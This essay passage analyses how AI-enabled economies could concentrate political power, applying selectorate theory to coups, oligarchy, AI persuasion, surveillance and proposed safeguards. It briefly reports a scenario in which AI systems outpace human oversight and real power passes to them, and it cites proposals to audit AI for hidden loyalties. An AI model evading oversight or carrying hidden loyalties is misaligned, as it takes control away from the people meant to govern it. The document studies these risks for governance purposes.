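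Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups argues that if AI systems were loyal to one person, that person could replace even the supporters who had helped him or her to power. In the earlier example without human labour, a leader who needed twenty supporters put about 9 percent of spending into public goods. That share would fall to 0.5 percent if the leader needed only one supporter. The other controllers would also lose their places, so they have a strong reason of their own to insist that security systems never answer to a single person.

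### Could controllers do without everyone else?

In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue that even artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work, doesn't promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, a ruler would still need some officials.

With only a thousand officials as essential supporters, public goods would make up 83 percent of spending in the same example. Outsiders would gain most if those officials were also hard to replace.

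In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Roger Myerson (2026) expects AI to affect some residents' leverage long before others'. He divides workers into "networkers", who could work from home during the covid-19 pandemic, and "caretakers", who had to work in person. Nineteenth-century motors replaced muscles, while electric communication made human brains more useful. These changes created a large, literate middle class, which may have helped democracy to spread. AI threatens that class's jobs, and Myerson fears that fewer people will direct larger organisations.

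On this account, nurses, builders and police officers would keep their leverage for longer. Controllers couldn't ignore a strike by the people who maintained the power lines. But these workers might find it harder to organise a strike than factory workers did. The online essay *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* describes ordinary citizens' influence as historically unusual and traces much of it to industrialisation, which brought large numbers of workers together in cities.

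Controllers would need good robots as well as good software to stop depending on caretakers. Forethought cites a rough 2025 estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, a figure that could fall below $1 with mass production. Robots would also have to become capable of all the physical jobs a state relies on.

*Gradual Disempowerment* raises almost the opposite doubt, that AI systems might do too much. Their work could become too fast and complicated for people to oversee, so real power might pass to the systems themselves, leaving no controllers to compete with each other. The hypothetical society needs machines capable enough to replace a workforce and obedient enough to serve whoever controls them, and it's far from certain that machines will be both.

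Present conditions are also far from the premise. According to *Extreme power concentration*, which Rose Hadshar wrote for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, no country has more than a quarter of the world's income and no company has as much as 1 percent. More than two billion people live in electoral democracies.

### Elections that decide very little

In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes one way a narrow group could take over without abolishing elections. In this scenario, candidates in the United States compete by offering voters material benefits, and the most generous one wins. Voters are content because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people read and believe.

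This society has two contests for power. The one for public office has a large selectorate and a large winning coalition, since everyone can vote and a candidate needs a majority. Voters are essential in that contest and receive benefits accordingly. The oligarchs' contest for control of the economy has a tiny selectorate, and it determines how much money the elected government has to hand out.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an elected government controls 40 units of an economy of 100. AI then makes the economy ten times larger, and the oligarchs leave the government 60 units out of 1,000. Voters receive 50 percent more than before, so they might not object. But their government's share of the economy has fallen from 40 percent to 6 percent, and the oligarchs could cut its 60 units to 10 the next year.

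If a candidate who promised to tax the oligarchs could win and then collect the tax, voters would still belong to the winning coalition in the full sense. If the oligarchs could block the candidate or ignore the new law, voters would be outsiders even though they had ballots. An observer might not be able to tell which was true until a candidate tried to impose such a tax.

In *Inequality <> Democracy <> ASI*, an essay from late 2026, the pseudonymous frmsaul expects somebody to try to establish a narrow ruling group quite soon. The essay argues that voters in rich democracies tolerate inequality because they think it produces economic growth. They also own part of that growth through pensions and houses. frmsaul expects voters to turn against inequality once artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people, does all the work and allocates all the capital, because inequality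 will then no longer produce growth.

Hadshar's voters are getting richer and so accept the oligarchs, while frmsaul's reject them because the oligarchs are no longer useful. Both reactions seem plausible. If frmsaul is right, wealthy owners who foresee being rejected have a motive to weaken elections first. The strength of that motive might depend on how easily they can move their wealth. von Knebel cites an argument that elites fear democracy less when they can move their capital abroad, because voters then can't tax them as heavily. Software is much easier to move than data centres or power stations.

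### When persuasion is cheaper than benefits

Factions that still needed a majority might win it without giving voters anything. In *AI and democracy*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) describes a hopeful and a bleak way AI might change what citizens know and dare to say.

In the hopeful scenario, citizens use AI to check politicians' claims and compare them with earlier statements. Page cites an experiment with about 3,000 participants in which people who researched political questions with AI became more accurate, by about as much as those who used ordinary internet searches. In Brazil, activists built a program called Rosie that searches the expense claims of members of parliament for suspicious items. Voters with such tools would be harder to fool, and politicians would have to offer them real benefits.

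Page adds the condition that the AI must serve the person using it, with little central influence from the company behind it. In an AI-run society, the people who control the AI are also competing for office. A faction might still supply honest tools that exposed its rival's lies, though it would have less reason to let those tools expose its own. Outsiders would benefit most from access to both factions' systems, but only if their votes counted.

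In the bleak scenario, AI makes surveillance cheap. Towards the end, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants, or roughly one for every 60 inhabitants. AI could watch every citizen for a fraction of what the Stasi cost, and a ruler would not have to keep 280,000 watchers loyal. AI surveillance would also make it harder for residents to discover how many others shared their complaints.

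*Polarization by Design* (December 2025) presents a formal model in which a policy needs majority support and an elite can pay to change how many people favour it. AI makes this persuasion cheaper and more precise. With only one elite, its best strategy tends to push public opinion towards an even split, and better persuasion technology speeds this up.

An elite would want a divided public because a narrow majority takes little persuasion to reverse. Suppose that 501,000 people out of a million support a policy. If circumstances change and the elite wants the opposite policy, it has to persuade just over 1,000 of them. If 800,000 had supported the original policy, it would have to persuade more than 300,000.

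Two opposed elites that alternate in office must also consider that the rival can reverse a small majority just as cheaply. Each may therefore try to build a majority too large for the other to undo. If the rival could persuade at most 250,000 people during its time in office, a majority of 800,000 would be safe. So cheaper persuasion can increase or reduce polarisation when elites compete, and a public that seems united may simply have heard from the side with the better technology.

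The selectorate model leaves out the possibility that a faction could use AI to persuade supporters instead of giving them benefits. It assumes that supporters know what they want and compare what each side offers. Suppose a faction could win a voter's support either with benefits worth $500 a year or with persuasion that costs $2,000 once. Benefits would be cheaper if the faction needed that support for less than four years. If AI cut the cost of persuasion to $20, persuasion would be far cheaper even in the first year. The winning coalition would be as large as before, but its members would no longer receive much for belonging to it.

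Competition could restore some of voters' bargaining power. If two factions were equally persuasive, their efforts might roughly cancel out, and real benefits could again decide close elections. A faction with a clear lead in AI would not need to offer those benefits. And if controllers could ignore election results, they would have no reason to spend even $20 on a voter's opinion.

### A forecast of 23 percent

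In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a November post for Forethought's newsletter, the pseudonymous nonplus (2026) estimates a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future.

The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who gave those two conditions together a 50 percent chance would get about 11.5 percent from cases where both hold. The ranges around the estimate are wide, and they combine gut judgements with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut judgements. The model may help keep the guesses consistent with each other, but it can't make them better informed.

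Most of the risk involves heads of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy getting ahead of democratic countries in AI and the elected leader of a democracy joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes that rely on a company leader alone add up to only about 8 percent, because the company's own government would probably notice its growing power and could stop it.

This is a sensible reason to worry less about companies, but a government that stops a company may take over its AI systems. The worry then shifts to the government's leader, and whether residents gain depends on whether that leader still needs their votes. If the head of government and the company are partners, as in one of the two largest routes, the government may not stop the company at all.

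The forecast also doesn't measure how likely the hypothetical society is. It excludes a ruling group of a hundred controllers as too large, but includes a group of twenty who share their wealth so generously that most people might live well.

### Might controllers look after outsiders anyway?

Governments already support many people who do no paid work and pose no threat, including the very old and people with severe disabilities. Selectorate theory can explain much of this support, because pensioners vote, most people expect to grow old, and disabled people have relatives whose support a politician may need. It probably can't explain all of it, since many voters also seem to want their government to help strangers. But it is unclear from this example whether twenty controllers would be as willing to help as millions of voters, most of whom know they may need help themselves one day.

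Great wealth would make it easier for rulers to be kind. Giving each of a million residents $50,000 a year would cost $50 billion, which is half of a $100 billion economy but only 0.5% of a $10 trillion one. Carvalho, too, thinks AI might bring superabundance.

A leader who cared only about staying in power would still have a reason to cut the $50 billion spent on residents. Suppose a challenger could spend the whole $10 trillion on twenty supporters. Ending that spending on residents would let the leader match the challenger by raising the offer to each supporter from $497.5 billion to $500 billion. But it's hard to believe that anyone with $497.5 billion would change sides for another 0.5%. With sums this large, even a slight preference for not letting people starve could outweigh the gain.

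Physical resources may be scarce even if money is not. *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that AI systems could outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials even while the economy grew. Rivalry between factions would make this worse. If one faction had 51 percent of the energy that runs the machines and its rival had 49, setting aside a twentieth of its share for outsiders would leave the first faction with 48.45 percent, less than its rival. Two closely matched factions might therefore be less generous than a single secure ruler.

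Selectorate theory allows that secure ruler to be generous. It assumes that leaders put survival first, but a leader who has paid off a small coalition has a lot left over and can spend it on everyone else. In the zero-labour example with ten supporters, the leader keeps 23,800 of the 32,250 in revenue, nearly three quarters.

Even a leader who spent the whole surplus on public goods would add only 119 units to the 2 supplied anyway. The total of 121 is less than the 149 that a selfish leader who needed 5,000 supporters would supply. The generous leader would also give up the reserve that protects against unexpected threats, and could not guarantee that a successor would be as generous.

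### Keeping several institutions able to act

Most proposals for preventing this outcome try to keep any one person or small group from commanding the most important AI systems. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers and that no single person direct enough of it to seize power. AI systems should follow the law, and government systems shouldn't serve a party's interests. Developers should let independent auditors check their systems for hidden loyalties and share advanced capabilities with several independent groups.

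Hadshar also wants several branches of government to have access to the best AI, according to Qureshi's summary of the interview. A legislature or court with much weaker systems than the executive's would struggle to understand what the executive was doing, let alone stop it.

These measures enlarge the winning coalition, the group whose support a leader needs to stay in power. Suppose a leader can keep command of the security systems only with the approval of 100 legislators and five judges. The winning coalition then has 105 members. In the zero-labour example, enlarging the coalition from 20 to 105 members would increase the share of spending that goes to public goods from 9 percent to 34 percent, even if no resident could vote.

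But if the leader can dismiss the legislators and judges, they are not really essential, and the coalition is as small as before. Buying from three companies has a similar weakness, since the leader might need the support of only three chief executives. Residents gain much more when at least one institution with a veto depends on their votes and can enforce its veto.

Some other proposals try to preserve residents' own power. Myerson suggests taxing AI to subsidise human education, because employers may otherwise invest in machines instead of people. Myerson also wants societies to strengthen the local foundations of their political institutions. Education would help residents organise and judge their leaders' actions, but it would give them bargaining power only while someone needed their skills.

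Carvalho considers competition policy a critical tool. Breaking up a dominant company would create more controllers, but under selectorate theory, that is an improvement only if a leader has to satisfy more of them. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests a drawback, because competition pushes companies to replace people. A society could end up with many rival AI companies that employ no people. The paper says nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing a gradual loss of human influence.

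Forethought is more optimistic about preventing a sudden seizure of power, as long as safeguards are in place before AI systems can help with it. A powerful leader acting alone could remove some of these safeguards, but not all. Forethought also argues that even very powerful people have reason to support them while none of those people knows who would otherwise gain control, much as uncertain elites insure themselves in Ghosal and Proto's model.

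Voters still have some influence over whether governments adopt any of this. The forecast by nonplus gives company leaders a fairly low chance of taking control because governments can stop them, and in democracies voters can still replace the government. A candidate who promises to spread control of AI more widely can ask for votes from people who still have jobs, pay taxes and serve in the army.
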